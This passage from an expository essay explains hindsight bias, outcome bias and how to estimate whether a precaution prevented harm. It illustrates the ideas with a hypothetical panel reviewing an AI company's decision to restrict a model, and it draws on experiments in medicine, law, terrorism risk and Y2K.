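This is lower than the 18.9% for a similar case because the quiet year cannot have been one of the 5 in which attackers would have succeeded regardless, while a new year could be. The panel should use its foresight judgments in the formula, not its updated ones, because dividing by 1 − r1 already accounts for the quiet year.

A panel can use the formula to check its consistency. The probability of prevention can never be higher than r0, so a panelist contradicts herself if she puts the risk without the restriction at 20% and then says there was a 40% chance that the restriction prevented an attack. Saying "it probably prevented an attack" means the probability is above one half, which requires r0 to be above one half too. If r1 is 5%, r0 has to be above 52.5%.

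Hindsight bias in the answer to question A carries over to question C and becomes larger. If the bias lowers r0 from 20% to 11% and r1 stays at 5%, the probability of prevention drops from 15.8% to less than 7%.

The formula depends on two assumptions. One, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, is that the restriction never causes the harm it is meant to prevent. This could be false here, because hospitals outside the group of vetted customers could not use the model to find flaws in their own software. In the extreme case, all 5 attacks under the restriction would fall in years that would otherwise have had none. The restriction would then have prevented an attack in all 20 of the years that would have had one without it, and the probability of prevention would be 20/95, or 21.1%. The probability is higher when the restriction sometimes causes attacks because the totals of 20 and 5 are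 fixed, so each attack it causes must be matched by another that it prevents.

Without monotonicity, the answer lies between 15.8% and 21.1%. Tian and Pearl prove that narrowing this range requires more assumptions. For the panel, this uncertainty is minor compared with disagreement about r0. An r0 of 10% gives a probability of prevention of about 5%, and an r0 of 40% gives about 37%.

The other assumption is that the company's choice to restrict was independent of how the year would have turned out under either choice. Tian and Pearl call this exogeneity. It is most easily violated when r0 comes from a record of other cases. Suppose 8% of the models that companies released freely led to a major attack. If the panel used that as r0, the formula would give only a 3.2% probability of prevention. But companies tend to restrict the models that worry them most, so the 8% comes from less worrying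 models and is too low for this one. The same problem arises if the company had private intelligence about an attacker that the panel's 20% doesn't take into account.

Tian and Pearl show how much this can matter with a lawsuit whose numbers they admit are contrived. Mr. A chose to take a drug and died. In an experiment that assigned the drug at random, 16 of every 1,000 patients who took it died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who did not, and the formula gives a probability of only 12.5% that the drug killed him. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of 1,000 non-users. At the experiment's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The non-users account for all 28, so no user would have died without the drug. It must therefore have killed both users who died, including Mr. A,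 and the correct probability is 100%. The panel has no randomized experiment to combine with its record, which is a reason to ask the company in detail why it chose as it did.

A panel may also want to sort years into finer categories than "major attack" and "quiet". *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects with ordinal outcomes* (2024) extends these methods to outcomes that come in degrees, such as no, some or severe damage. Assuming monotonicity narrows the range of possible answers, as it does with two outcomes.

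### How much of the measured shift is rational

If outcomes can be evidence, the people in the experiments may simply have been learning from them. Lawyers have argued about this since the 1990s, because jurors in accident cases know that the accident happened. *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, a law article, describes two camps. Behavioral economists hold that jurors overestimate the probability that the defendant was at fault, and have proposed changing the legal standard or requiring stronger evidence. Rational choice theorists, including Kelman and colleagues and the judge Richard Posner, reply that jurors seldom know exactly what the defendant did. If carelessness makes accidents more likely, an accident is some evidence of carelessness, and jurors who take it into account are following Bayes' rule.

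Experiments on the rational choice side support part of this. People who could easily calculate how probable an outcome had been did not revise the figure after hearing the outcome. They did revise it when they could not work out the earlier probability, or when they learned that the outcome came from a hidden feature of the situation and not from chance. This is sensible, since someone who sees a coin land heads should still put the chance at 50% if the coin was fair, but not after learning that a hidden weight made it land that way.

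The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019). He argues that it is often rational to shift one's judgment after learning the outcome, even when the question is what other people's evidence supported at the time. Reviewers rarely have all of that evidence, because a railroad employee or a therapist knows things that no briefing conveys. Since evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, a derailment or a patient's violence is a sign that the missing evidence pointed that way too.

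Hedden thinks the outcome matters even to a reviewer who has the whole file, because it is often unclear what a body of evidence supports. He imagines an analyst with data on a chemical and a rare cancer who has forgotten how to write one step of the formula. One version gives exposed people a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the analyst should suspect that the first version was right. The panel could reason similarly about the company's test results if its members could not agree on what the results meant.

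Hedden therefore concludes that trying to remove hindsight bias from juries may be a step in the wrong direction. He concedes that people can shift their judgments further than the evidence warrants, or shift them because they want closure or to protect their self-esteem.

In *only fools avoid hindsight bias*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst extends the argument to a person's own past opinions. Suppose you are guessing how confident Dorst's brother is that Dorst likes broccoli. When you learn that Dorst does like it, you should raise your guess, because his brother probably knows. Dorst says the same applies to your own earlier opinion if you aren't sure exactly what it was and you trust your judgment to tend toward the truth.

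Readers of the post objected that someone who gave a probability in 2022 should simply repeat it when asked about it now. Dorst answers that the number a person names may not capture their real opinion. That may be true, but it does not help a witness who has to report what she wrote. If the company's engineers recorded a probability before the release, the panel knows the number, and the quiet year does not change it.

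Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000) defend hindsight bias more mildly, as a by-product of updating one's knowledge. In a 1999 version of the paper, they report that their model accounted for 75% of the cases in which people showed either the bias or its reverse, and that helping people recall what they had known reduced the bias.

Fischhoff's experiments allow a partial test of the stronger defenses. Students in his first experiment raised their estimates even for outcomes that never happened. This does not prove irrationality, because they believed the reports, and a reader should react to a false report she believes exactly as she would to a true one. The size of the shift does not prove it either. When something happens whose chance a Bayesian was unsure of, her estimate of that chance should rise by the variance of the chances she considered possible, divided by her original estimate.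 For an outcome put at 25%, the average rise of 10.8 points would be correct for someone whose uncertainty about that 25% had a standard deviation of about 16 points, which is not unreasonable after reading 150 words about an obscure war.

The second experiment, in which students tried to answer as if they did not know the ending, is harder to defend. On Hedden's and Dorst's account, these students could still use the ending as a clue to what they would have thought. If they used it well, then over many cases in which the ending was true, their answers should match those of students who heard no ending. False endings cannot test this, because they would mislead even a perfect reasoner. But one version of each account had the true ending, and these are the average probabilities that students gave to it:

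| Account | Students who heard no ending | Students who heard the true ending and tried to ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| British and Gurkhas | 29.4% | 29.8% |
| Near-riot in Atlanta | 11.3% | 24.6% |
| Therapy case, Mrs. Dewar | 34.4% | 52.8% |
| Therapy case, George | 26.9% | 35.9% |
| Average | 25.5% | 35.8% |

Students who knew the truth overshot by about 10 points on average, slightly more than the 9.2 points for all endings together. The left-hand column shows that uninformed students gave the true endings 25.5%, while pure guessing among four endings would give 25%. Their opinions did not track the truth, so the true ending was no clue to what students would have thought without knowing it, and the justified shift for this material was close to zero.

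Fischhoff used only four accounts, and he may have happened to choose ones with unexpected endings. A defender could also say that the students had good reason to think they would have predicted better. Their mistake would then be trusting their own foresight too much, which Dorst allows for. A panelist who makes the same mistake will be just as wrong about what the company could have known.

His third experiment, on guessing other students' answers, gives a similar result. The guesses for the true endings were 8.8 points higher among students who had heard them. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, thinks that this kind of bias, in which people misjudge what others believed, affects courts, but says that researchers have not adequately separated it from the rational use of outcomes in judging other people's beliefs. The results for the true endings partly separate the two, since rational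 use should not make guesses consistently too high.

How much a panel may shift its answer to question A therefore depends on how much it does not know about the earlier situation. If it has the company's test results, the messages of the people who discussed them and the forecasts they wrote down, it can learn little more from the quiet year. If it has few such records, Hedden's argument is stronger, but in the case worked out here, even a panelist who took the quiet year fully into account would lower the 20% by only about one percentage point.

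## Judging a decision by its result

A panelist who lowers the 20% by only one percentage point after the quiet year has answered question A correctly, but can still get question B wrong by rating the company's decision according to how the year turned out. Baron and Hershey designed their experiments to isolate this error. Participants read every probability the decision maker had known, and two versions of a case differed only in the ending. Unless participants disbelieved the stated odds, any difference in their ratings had to come from the ending.

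### The surgical cases

Twenty students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), after a reminder to judge the quality of the thinking. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

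The students rated both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no but still rated successes higher than failures, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but their ratings of successes and failures differed by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

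Some students might have taken "bad decision" to mean a decision that ended badly, or blamed the physician's surgical skill. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey told 29 students that other staff would carry out the operation and that the physician knew nothing relevant beyond what the students had read. They also excluded the ratings of anyone who thought that outcomes should count. The outcome should then have had no effect, but students still rated successful decisions slightly higher, by 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30, and expected the successful physicians to be slightly more competent in future.

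In another experiment, people preferred the worse decision maker. Participants read about a student who drew a card from a deck of unknown composition, where red won $20 and black won nothing, and then switched to an ordinary deck for the second draw. A black card is a reason to leave the unknown deck and a red card is a reason to stay with it, so switching after a loss was a better decision than switching after a win. Of the 29 participants whose student won both times, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 whose student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

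Baron and Hershey suspected that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it, so that a patient's death makes the risk of surgery seem a stronger objection. They found this pattern when a physician had made the decision but not when the patient had. Because the ratings showed outcome bias in both situations, attention can be only part of the explanation. Some participants treated luck as a personal trait, and one wrote that a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions." Others seemed to follow the rule of thumb that bad results come from bad decisions. This rule is often sensible, but it does not apply to someone who already knows everything the decision maker knew.

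### The replication

The first experiment had only 20 participants, so its estimate of the effect was very uncertain. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each person read only one version and had to answer questions about the 8% risk and the ending correctly before rating the decision. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed (d = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). Both effects are about twice the average effect of hindsight bias in the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, or larger, but they come from a single case that may produce unusually strong outcome bias.

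Unlike the Pennsylvania students, most of these participants thought they should take the outcome into account. When Aiyer and colleagues asked them about this on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the group averages were between 4.1 and 4.5. Only 44 people chose 1 or 2, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

People may have been defending the ratings they had just given, since the question about outcomes came afterwards. Some may also have thought that "the outcome" included the possible results of the operation, which should count. When participants explained their ratings in their own words, only about one in six cited the outcome. A panel chair therefore can't rely on members' stated reasons, or on their agreement that the outcome should not influence them, to tell whether it did.

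### Reviewers who know the work

Professional reviewers show the effect as well. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which patients had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury became permanent and rose by 28 points when a permanent one became temporary.

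The anesthesiologists relied on their own sense of reasonable practice, without the exact odds that Baron and Hershey's students had. Some may have reasoned that a permanent injury pointed to a mistake that the case summary left out. The experiment shows that the injury changed their verdicts, but it does not show how much of the change was bias.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added a group that heard no ending, which neither Baron and Hershey's surgical experiments nor the replication had. They sent four cases to 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners, who rated the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. These are the results for three of the cases:

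| Case | Judgment | Bad ending | No ending | Good ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Physicians who rated the care adequate | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Abdominal pain | Average estimated chance of a bad outcome | 32% | 15% | 20% |
| Trauma | Physicians who rated the care adequate | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Trauma | Average estimated chance of a bad outcome | 44% | 32% | 32% |
| Chest pain | Physicians who rated the care adequate | 5% | 8% | 24% |
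| Chest pain | Average estimated chance of a bad outcome | 62% | 49% | 38% |

A bad outcome lowered ratings most in the abdominal pain case, where most physicians otherwise approved of the care. A good outcome raised ratings most in the chest pain case, where few physicians otherwise approved. The outcome made no difference in the fourth case, a headache that the researchers had chosen as an example of excellent care. Hindsight bias and outcome bias both seem to be involved, since a bad outcome raised the estimated chance of harm and lowered the rating of the care. The study cannot show how much of the lower rating came from the higher estimate.

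Reviewers can also be influenced by the result even when they write mostly about the reasoning. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored the trainees' diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, where 5 or less was insufficient. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, yet most of the supervisors' written feedback was about the process rather than the result.

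Training in investigation may help a little. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people, 41 of them experts in patient safety, descriptions of three hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation into each. The average rating of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 to 3.25 on a five-point scale as the harm increased from little or none to death, while ratings of how avoidable the incident was hardly changed. This looks like outcome bias rather than hindsight bias, because people assigned more blame without judging the incident more avoidable.

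Lea and colleagues report a weaker effect among the experts. But ten of the 41 chose at least one punitive recommendation after a death, compared with six after little or no harm. The increase in percentage points is about the same as the general public's, although it amounts to only four people.

### Liability and blame

Negligence trials are prone to both biases. According to the law article *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. American courts often describe reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, a defendant is negligent for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

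In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) based an experiment with 76 Stanford students on this formula. One group listened to a planning meeting about a new drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to raise the bridge in winter if the river threatened to flood, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage. Hiring the operator was worthwhile if the probability of a preventable flood was above 10% a year. The other students heard almost the same testimony at a trial. In their version, the city had not hired an operator. A barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing.

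Only 6 of the 25 students at the planning meeting (24%) thought the city should hire the operator. Of the 26 who heard the ordinary trial, 15 (58%) found the city liable for not hiring the operator. For a third group, the judge added a warning that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked the jurors to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. This had practically no effect, and 14 of those 25 students (56%) found the city liable. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the students only had to think about alternatives, whereas people in the experiments where this kind of advice had worked had to write down their alternatives or reasons.

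Students at the trials also gave higher probabilities for a flood, which suggests hindsight bias. But Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people could have settled on a verdict and then chosen a probability on the matching side of 10%. Students who found the city liable put the probability at 17.8% on average, compared with 6.5% for those who did not. At the meeting, students who wanted to hire the operator put it at 15.9% on average, compared with 7.0% for those who did not. If students did choose a verdict first, what looks like hindsight bias in their probabilities would partly be outcome bias. A panel has the same problem if its members know which probability would justify the verdict they already favor.

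The experiment has other limitations. Only the trial involved blame, and the students decided alone, without the discussion a jury would have. The planners may also have been the ones who erred, because people may underestimate a danger that has not yet caused harm, a possibility Kamin and Rachlinski call "foresight bias." That would be just as awkward for courts, which are supposed to judge defendants by what seemed reasonable beforehand.

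Telling people the odds may not change how they assign blame. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, gave 180 adults twelve imaginary terrorist attacks, ranging from a cyberattack to a nuclear explosion. Some participants rated how high a budget priority the government should give to preventing each attack, and others rated how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent it. Half of each group also saw a ranking of the attacks by likelihood, supposedly from experts. With the ranking, the correlation between likelihood and budget priority rose from about zero to 0.67, but the correlation between likelihood and blame stayed at about zero.

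This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because each group had only about 18 people. A ranking also doesn't show whether the least likely attack has a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million. A more troubling result comes from another of the studies, in which nearly 300 members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession recommends weighing harms by their probability, also set budget priorities for imaginary attacks. On average, their priorities correlated 0.63 with how much they would blame the government and only 0.23 with how likely they thought the attacks were. An official who expects the public to judge in the same way has a reason to spend money guarding against the attacks that would bring the most blame, even if others are more likely.

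In a well-known case, Italy prosecuted experts who had failed to warn the public before an earthquake. Small earthquakes had been shaking the city of L'Aquila for months when a government commission on major risks met there on March 31, 2009. Shortly before the meeting, an official of the civil protection agency said in a television interview that the tremors posed no danger because they were releasing energy. Six days after the meeting, a large earthquake killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted the official and six scientific experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had accused the seven of assessing the risk carelessly and giving residents false reassurance. They did not claim that anyone could have predicted the earthquake. In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six experts and reduced the official's sentence to two years, and Italy's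 highest court upheld that ruling in 2015.

One way to look for outcome bias here is to imagine that the tremors had died away, as they usually do. The claim that small tremors make a large one less likely would still have been bad science, so a reviewer could criticize the official for it without knowing what happened next. The experts had called a large earthquake unlikely but had not ruled it out, which would then have seemed reasonable. The appeals court distinguished between the official and the experts in roughly the same way. This does not prove that the first court was biased, since its judges also had to decide what duty the experts owed to the public, but the fact that the earthquake happened could not settle that question.

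### When a result is fair evidence

A reviewer can learn something about a decision from its result if the decision maker knew things the reviewer does not. Baron and Hershey distinguish information that only the decision maker had, information that only the reviewer has, and information they share. Only the reviewer has the result, so it cannot make the decision better or worse, but it can be a clue to what the decision maker knew or did. In *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), they returned to the question of when it is justified to judge a decision by its result.

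Suppose that nine out of ten surgeons check a patient's history carefully before operating, and that 8% of patients die when the surgeon checks and 20% die when the surgeon does not. A reviewer who knows nothing else should put the chance that a given surgeon skipped the check at 10%. If the patient dies, the chance rises to 0.020/0.092, or about 22%. If the patient lives, it falls only to about 9%. If the file shows that the surgeon did the check, the chance that the surgeon skipped it is zero whether the patient lived or died. A reviewer who still thinks less of the surgeon after a death is showing outcome bias.

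Results are therefore most useful when the file contains little information, especially if the decision maker has reasons to hide what is missing. To be useful, a result must also depend on the quality of the decision. A patient's death depends partly on the surgeon's care, but the earthquake at L'Aquila would have happened whatever the commission said. The court could learn something from the earthquake about how dangerous the situation had been, but nothing directly about how carefully the experts had assessed it.

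According to *Hindsight Evidence*, courts have not systematically treated outcomes as possible evidence of how good a decision was, and the rules differ between areas of law.

The quiet year is poor evidence of whether the AI company decided carefully, because a quiet year was likely under the restriction either way. A major attack would have been a better reason to check whether the file was missing something.

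### A costly precaution and a quiet year

If the L'Aquila commission had told residents to sleep outdoors and the tremors had then faded, residents would have remembered the cold nights, and nobody could have pointed to a life that the advice saved. The AI company's restriction has the same problem, because customers can document the sales they lost, but nobody can document an attack that the restriction prevented.

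Hand's formula shows how this can mislead even an unbiased reviewer. Suppose a major attack would do $1 billion of damage, and the restriction cost $100 million and lowered the risk from 20% to 5%. Its expected benefit was 15% of $1 billion, or $150 million, so it was a good decision. With these risks, the probability that it prevented an attack is still only 15.8%, so the panel would be right to conclude that it probably prevented nothing. It does not follow that the restriction was excessive, because the company had to weigh the cost against the expected benefit beforehand.

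Hindsight bias can also lead the panel to the same verdict. If the quiet year makes the panel estimate the risk without the restriction at 11% instead of 20%, the expected benefit falls to $60 million. The $100 million restriction then looks excessive, even if the panel applies the formula correctly.

Both arguments suggest that panels will tend to call a precaution excessive after a year in which nothing went wrong, but the experiments support this only indirectly. The closest evidence comes from Baron and Hershey's experiment with gambles, in which 40 people rated other people's choices on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man took a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his choice at 9.3 on average when they read that he would have won the $300, and at 15.1 when he would have won nothing. Across four such pairs, they rated the cautious choice about five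 points lower when the gamble would have won.

A panelist who assumes that the year would have been quiet anyway is in a similar position to the people who gave the 9.3. But Baron and Hershey told their participants what would have happened, whereas the panelist has to imagine it, and creeping determinism makes another quiet year the easiest outcome to imagine. The participants still approved of the cautious choice, but less strongly.

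Another of their cases suggests the opposite. A physician orders an X-ray for a woman with a 5% chance of cancer, although the two have agreed to treat her at once only if the chance is at least 20%. Even a positive result would raise it only to about 17%, so the test could not change their decision. When the test was negative and the woman turned out to be healthy, participants rated the decision to test at 16.8. When she was healthy and had not been tested, they rated the correct decision not to test at −1.0. People can evidently approve of a needless precaution when all goes well, perhaps because an X-ray is familiar and fairly cheap. A year of lost sales is unfamiliar and expensive, and the customers who lost them will complain to the panel.

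None of these experiments asked people to judge an expensive precaution without telling them what would have happened otherwise. Kamin and Rachlinski could have added a group that heard about a city that hired the operator and had no flood. Most people in that group would probably have called the expense a waste, since 76% of the students at the planning meeting thought the operator was not worth the money.

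## When the harm that was warned of does not happen

In most experiments on hindsight bias, people learn that something happened, such as the flood that Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors heard about, a British victory or a patient's death. A panel that reviews a warning after a year without the predicted harm learns that something did not happen. The experiments are a good guide for such a panel only if non-events distort judgment in the same way.

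Learning that an event did not happen should logically make it look less likely in hindsight. Fischhoff's students divided 100% among four endings to the war with the Gurkhas, so anyone who raised the chance of one ending had to lower the total for the others. Students who heard no ending gave about 66% in total to the three that did not happen, a Gurkha victory and two kinds of stalemate, while students who heard that the British had won gave them about 43%. The chances of "an attack" and "no attack" also have to add up to 100%, so a panelist who finds the quiet year more predictable than it was must also think an attack was less likely than it was.

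People may not treat the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't as one question. A panelist asked how likely an attack was will think about attackers, not about the many ways a year can pass without an attack. In their meta-analysis, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that the bias was smaller when people learned that an event had not occurred than when they learned that it had. However, Pezzo and Beckstead found no significant difference in *The Effects of Disappointment on Hindsight Bias for Real-World Outcomes*. They asked 153 college students how likely 30 events in their own lives were over the next two months, and later asked them to recall their estimates. This suggests that the bias isn't limited to events that happen, though it doesn't prove that the two effects are equal.

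A non-event may produce less hindsight bias because it leaves less to explain. The experiment with the invented battle showed that the bias depends on whether people can explain the outcome, and a quiet year has no first sign, turning point or culprit. But witnesses will offer our panel two explanations, that there was never much of a threat or that the restriction worked. Only the first gives a panelist a reason to lower their estimate of what the risk would have been without the restriction.

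The bias can also be hard to detect when the harm is rare. Fischhoff found that learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If the risk of an attack was 2%, doubling the odds of a quiet year raises its probability only from 98% to 99%. An experimenter could easily miss a shift of one point, but it halves the judged risk of an attack, and with it the apparent value of preventing one. The outcomes Fischhoff studied were much less lopsided, so the doubling may not apply to such rare events.

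### Terror forecasts and the quiet year that followed

The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, followed by letters containing anthrax, left many Americans expecting more. Baruch Fischhoff and three other researchers recorded these expectations while they were fresh. The survey is described in Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*. Between November 10 and 29, 2001, 973 people aged 13 to 88, from a nationally representative panel, gave the probability that each of eight things would happen to them in the next 12 months:

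- Five concerned terrorism: being hurt in an attack, having trouble sleeping because of the situation, traveling less than usual, screening mail for suspicious items, and taking antibiotics against anthrax.
- Three were routine risks: getting the flu, being the victim of some other violent crime, and dying from any cause.

They then answered the same questions for the "average American". The scale ran from 0% (impossible) to 100% (certain). Among people living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, the five terrorism items averaged 37.4% for men and 41.6% for women. These averages cover all five items, so they are not estimates of the chance of being hurt.

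A year later, between November 15 and December 30, 2002, the researchers invited 869 of the same people to answer again, and 532 adults and 50 teenagers did (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003, *Evaluating the Success of Terror Risk Communications*). Nothing like September 11 had happened in the meantime. The attacks killed 2,977 people, while terrorism against the United States killed 27 Americans worldwide in one of the two following years and 35 in the other, according to Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2017) in *Recollection Bias and Its Underpinnings*.

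*Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) compares people's estimates from 2001 and 2002. The estimates had changed in ways that fitted the experiences people reported, but people did not recognize the change. According to a Carnegie Mellon University press release, *Emotions continue to influence Americans' reaction to 9/11* (2005), respondents in 2002 thought future attacks less likely than they had in 2001, and they remembered their 2001 predictions as more optimistic than they really were. The researchers also tried an intensive procedure to restore the earlier point of view, but it failed.

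The study also found that these memories depended on people's mood when they were remembering. In 2001, each respondent had written about what in the attacks made them most angry, afraid or sad. In 2002, half of them reread their own passage, then saw a picture and heard a news clip chosen to bring back the same emotion. Fear raised people's estimates of future risk and anger lowered them. People made angry also remembered having been more optimistic, and people made fearful remembered having been more pessimistic. Reliving the emotion did not reduce the hindsight bias. A panel that asks a witness to think back to how things felt before the release may therefore learn more about how the witness feels now than about how they felt then. In the press release, Fischhoff advises looking for historical records when judging past decisions instead of relying on memory.

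This is the best available evidence on a feared harm that did not happen, because the researchers had people's original answers and a large national sample. It does not show why people remembered giving lower estimates of the risk than they had. They may have adjusted their memories to fit a year without another attack, or to fit their current opinion, which had also become more optimistic. Either would lower the remembered estimates, so the survey cannot separate them, though the effect of mood on memory suggests that people's present state of mind matters a good deal. The respondents were also recalling their own forecasts, and nobody asked them how likely another attack would have been without the new security measures, which is the kind of question a panel faces.

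### Remembering Y2K

Once January 1, 2000 had passed, people could compare their expectations about the Year 2000 problem with the result, whereas a terrorist attack that has not happened may still happen. Pease and colleagues (2003), in *Memory Distortions for Pre-Y2K Expectancies*, reported hindsight bias in what people remembered having expected.

Y2K also shows how an accurate memory can mislead a reviewer. People rightly expected less trouble as organizations repaired their systems during 1999, and Senator Bennett had changed his own forecast for that reason. Someone who recalls expecting little trouble may be correctly remembering December 1999, when most of the money had already been spent. That memory is weak evidence of the risk in earlier years, when organizations were deciding whether to pay for repairs.

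In the AI example, an engineer who says "we weren't really worried" may be remembering the months after the company restricted the model. Her low estimate would then be of the risk with the restriction, which was 5% in the invented figures used earlier. A panel that mistook it for the risk without the restriction would conclude that there was almost nothing to prevent. The panel should therefore ask every witness when they held the opinion they remember, and whether the restriction was already in place or expected at that time.

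### People who deny that they were surprised

Fischhoff and his colleagues compared memories with recorded forecasts, but nobody had asked a similar sample about terrorism before September 11. So after the attacks, the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser asked people whether they now thought the risk of a terrorist attack was higher than they had thought before. A rational person would say yes, because an attack on that scale had seemed so unlikely that it should have raised their estimate. But Viscusi and Zeckhauser suspected that many people would not say yes, because they would remember their old estimates as higher than they had been.

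Viscusi and Zeckhauser call it "recollection bias" when people say that their estimate did not rise. Their first study, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism*, surveyed students at Harvard and the Wharton School. In 2013 they put the same question to 910 American adults, along with a similar one about the bombing of the Boston Marathon that April, which killed three people. The answers, in percent, were:

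| Current risk compared with what the person remembers believing before the attack | Students, 2002–2004: September 11 | Adults, 2013: September 11 | Adults, 2013: Boston Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 43 | 33 | 39 |
| The same | 26 | 40 | 53 |
| Lower | 31 | 28 | 8 |

Only 21.5% of the adults said that the risk was higher in both cases.

The argument that the other answers are mistaken depends on how strongly people should react to a surprise. Viscusi and Zeckhauser give the example of a person who puts the yearly chance of an event at about 0.1%, without much confidence. If the event then happens, the person should raise the estimate to about 9%. Years without an event should change an estimate much less. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 10%, based on more experience, should still put it at 8.7% after 15 years without an event. Those years alone would therefore not justify returning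 to the earlier estimate.

Better protection is the obvious possible explanation. Airlines had tightened security and the United States had attacked al Qaeda, the group behind September 11, so a person could reasonably believe that the risk had gone back down. Viscusi and Zeckhauser answer that insurance prices implied a higher risk. Before September 11, Chicago's airports paid $125,000 for $750 million of cover. Afterwards they paid $6.9 million for $150 million, roughly 275 times as much per dollar of cover.

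That answer is good for the students but weaker for the adults surveyed in 2013, who had seen twelve years without another attack of the same kind. The last row of the table also suggests that many of them were thinking about protection. More than a quarter said the risk was lower than they had believed before September 11, after which airport screening changed visibly. Only 8% said so about the Boston bombing, which had happened just months earlier. Nobody had recorded these people's earlier beliefs, so any one person's answer could be correct. But the surveys show that most people remember no lasting increase in their estimates, and that many of them are probably wrong.

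The two terror surveys point to opposite errors in memory. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think that people remember their old estimates as higher than they were, whereas Fischhoff and his colleagues found that people remembered theirs as lower. Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose that people start from what they believe now when they reconstruct what they believed then, which would produce both results. Before September 11 people thought little about terrorism, and after the attack they may have moved their remembered estimates up towards their new opinion. In late 2001 they were very worried, and after a quiet year they moved their remembered estimates down.

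Such memories can also affect what people want done. In the 2013 survey, people who said neither attack had raised their estimate were about ten percentage points less likely to favor profiling airline passengers to avoid an extra half hour in line. This was true even after Viscusi and Zeckhauser controlled for how many deaths each person currently expected. People seem to have judged the measure partly by whether they thought the danger had grown. Similarly, a panelist who believes the danger from AI models has always been about the same may see less reason for a restriction than one who remembers being alarmed by the company's test results.

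### Near misses

A year without a disaster may still contain a near miss, an event that caused no harm but easily could have. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) count an event as a near miss only if harm was avoided by chance, which excludes disasters that somebody averted with a last-minute effort.

People often mistake a lucky escape for evidence of safety. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organizations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures, because they treat near misses as successes and then feel safer. In one of their experiments, all participants received the same data on how often failures occurred, but those who also read about earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk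 people calculate from the risk they feel, and argue that near misses lower the felt risk.

The same researchers found this pattern with natural disasters in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011). According to a Newswise release, people who had experienced a near miss with flooding or a possible hurricane did less to protect themselves when a new danger threatened, and this was true of both professional risk experts and the general public.

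But a near miss can also alarm people. Tinsley and colleagues found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. Those who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and made riskier choices, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. Suppose a storm topples a tree, which lands a yard from a house. The owner may conclude that the house can withstand storms or that the next tree could come through the roof. The facts support the second conclusion much better, because the strength of the house had no effect on where the tree fell.

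Some people seem more inclined than others towards one of these interpretations. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* tested 21 questions on 298 people recruited online and kept ten that measured this tendency. Scores on those ten questions predicted how people responded to a description of a near disaster. Two panelists can therefore draw opposite lessons from the same incident report, perhaps mostly because of their own inclinations.

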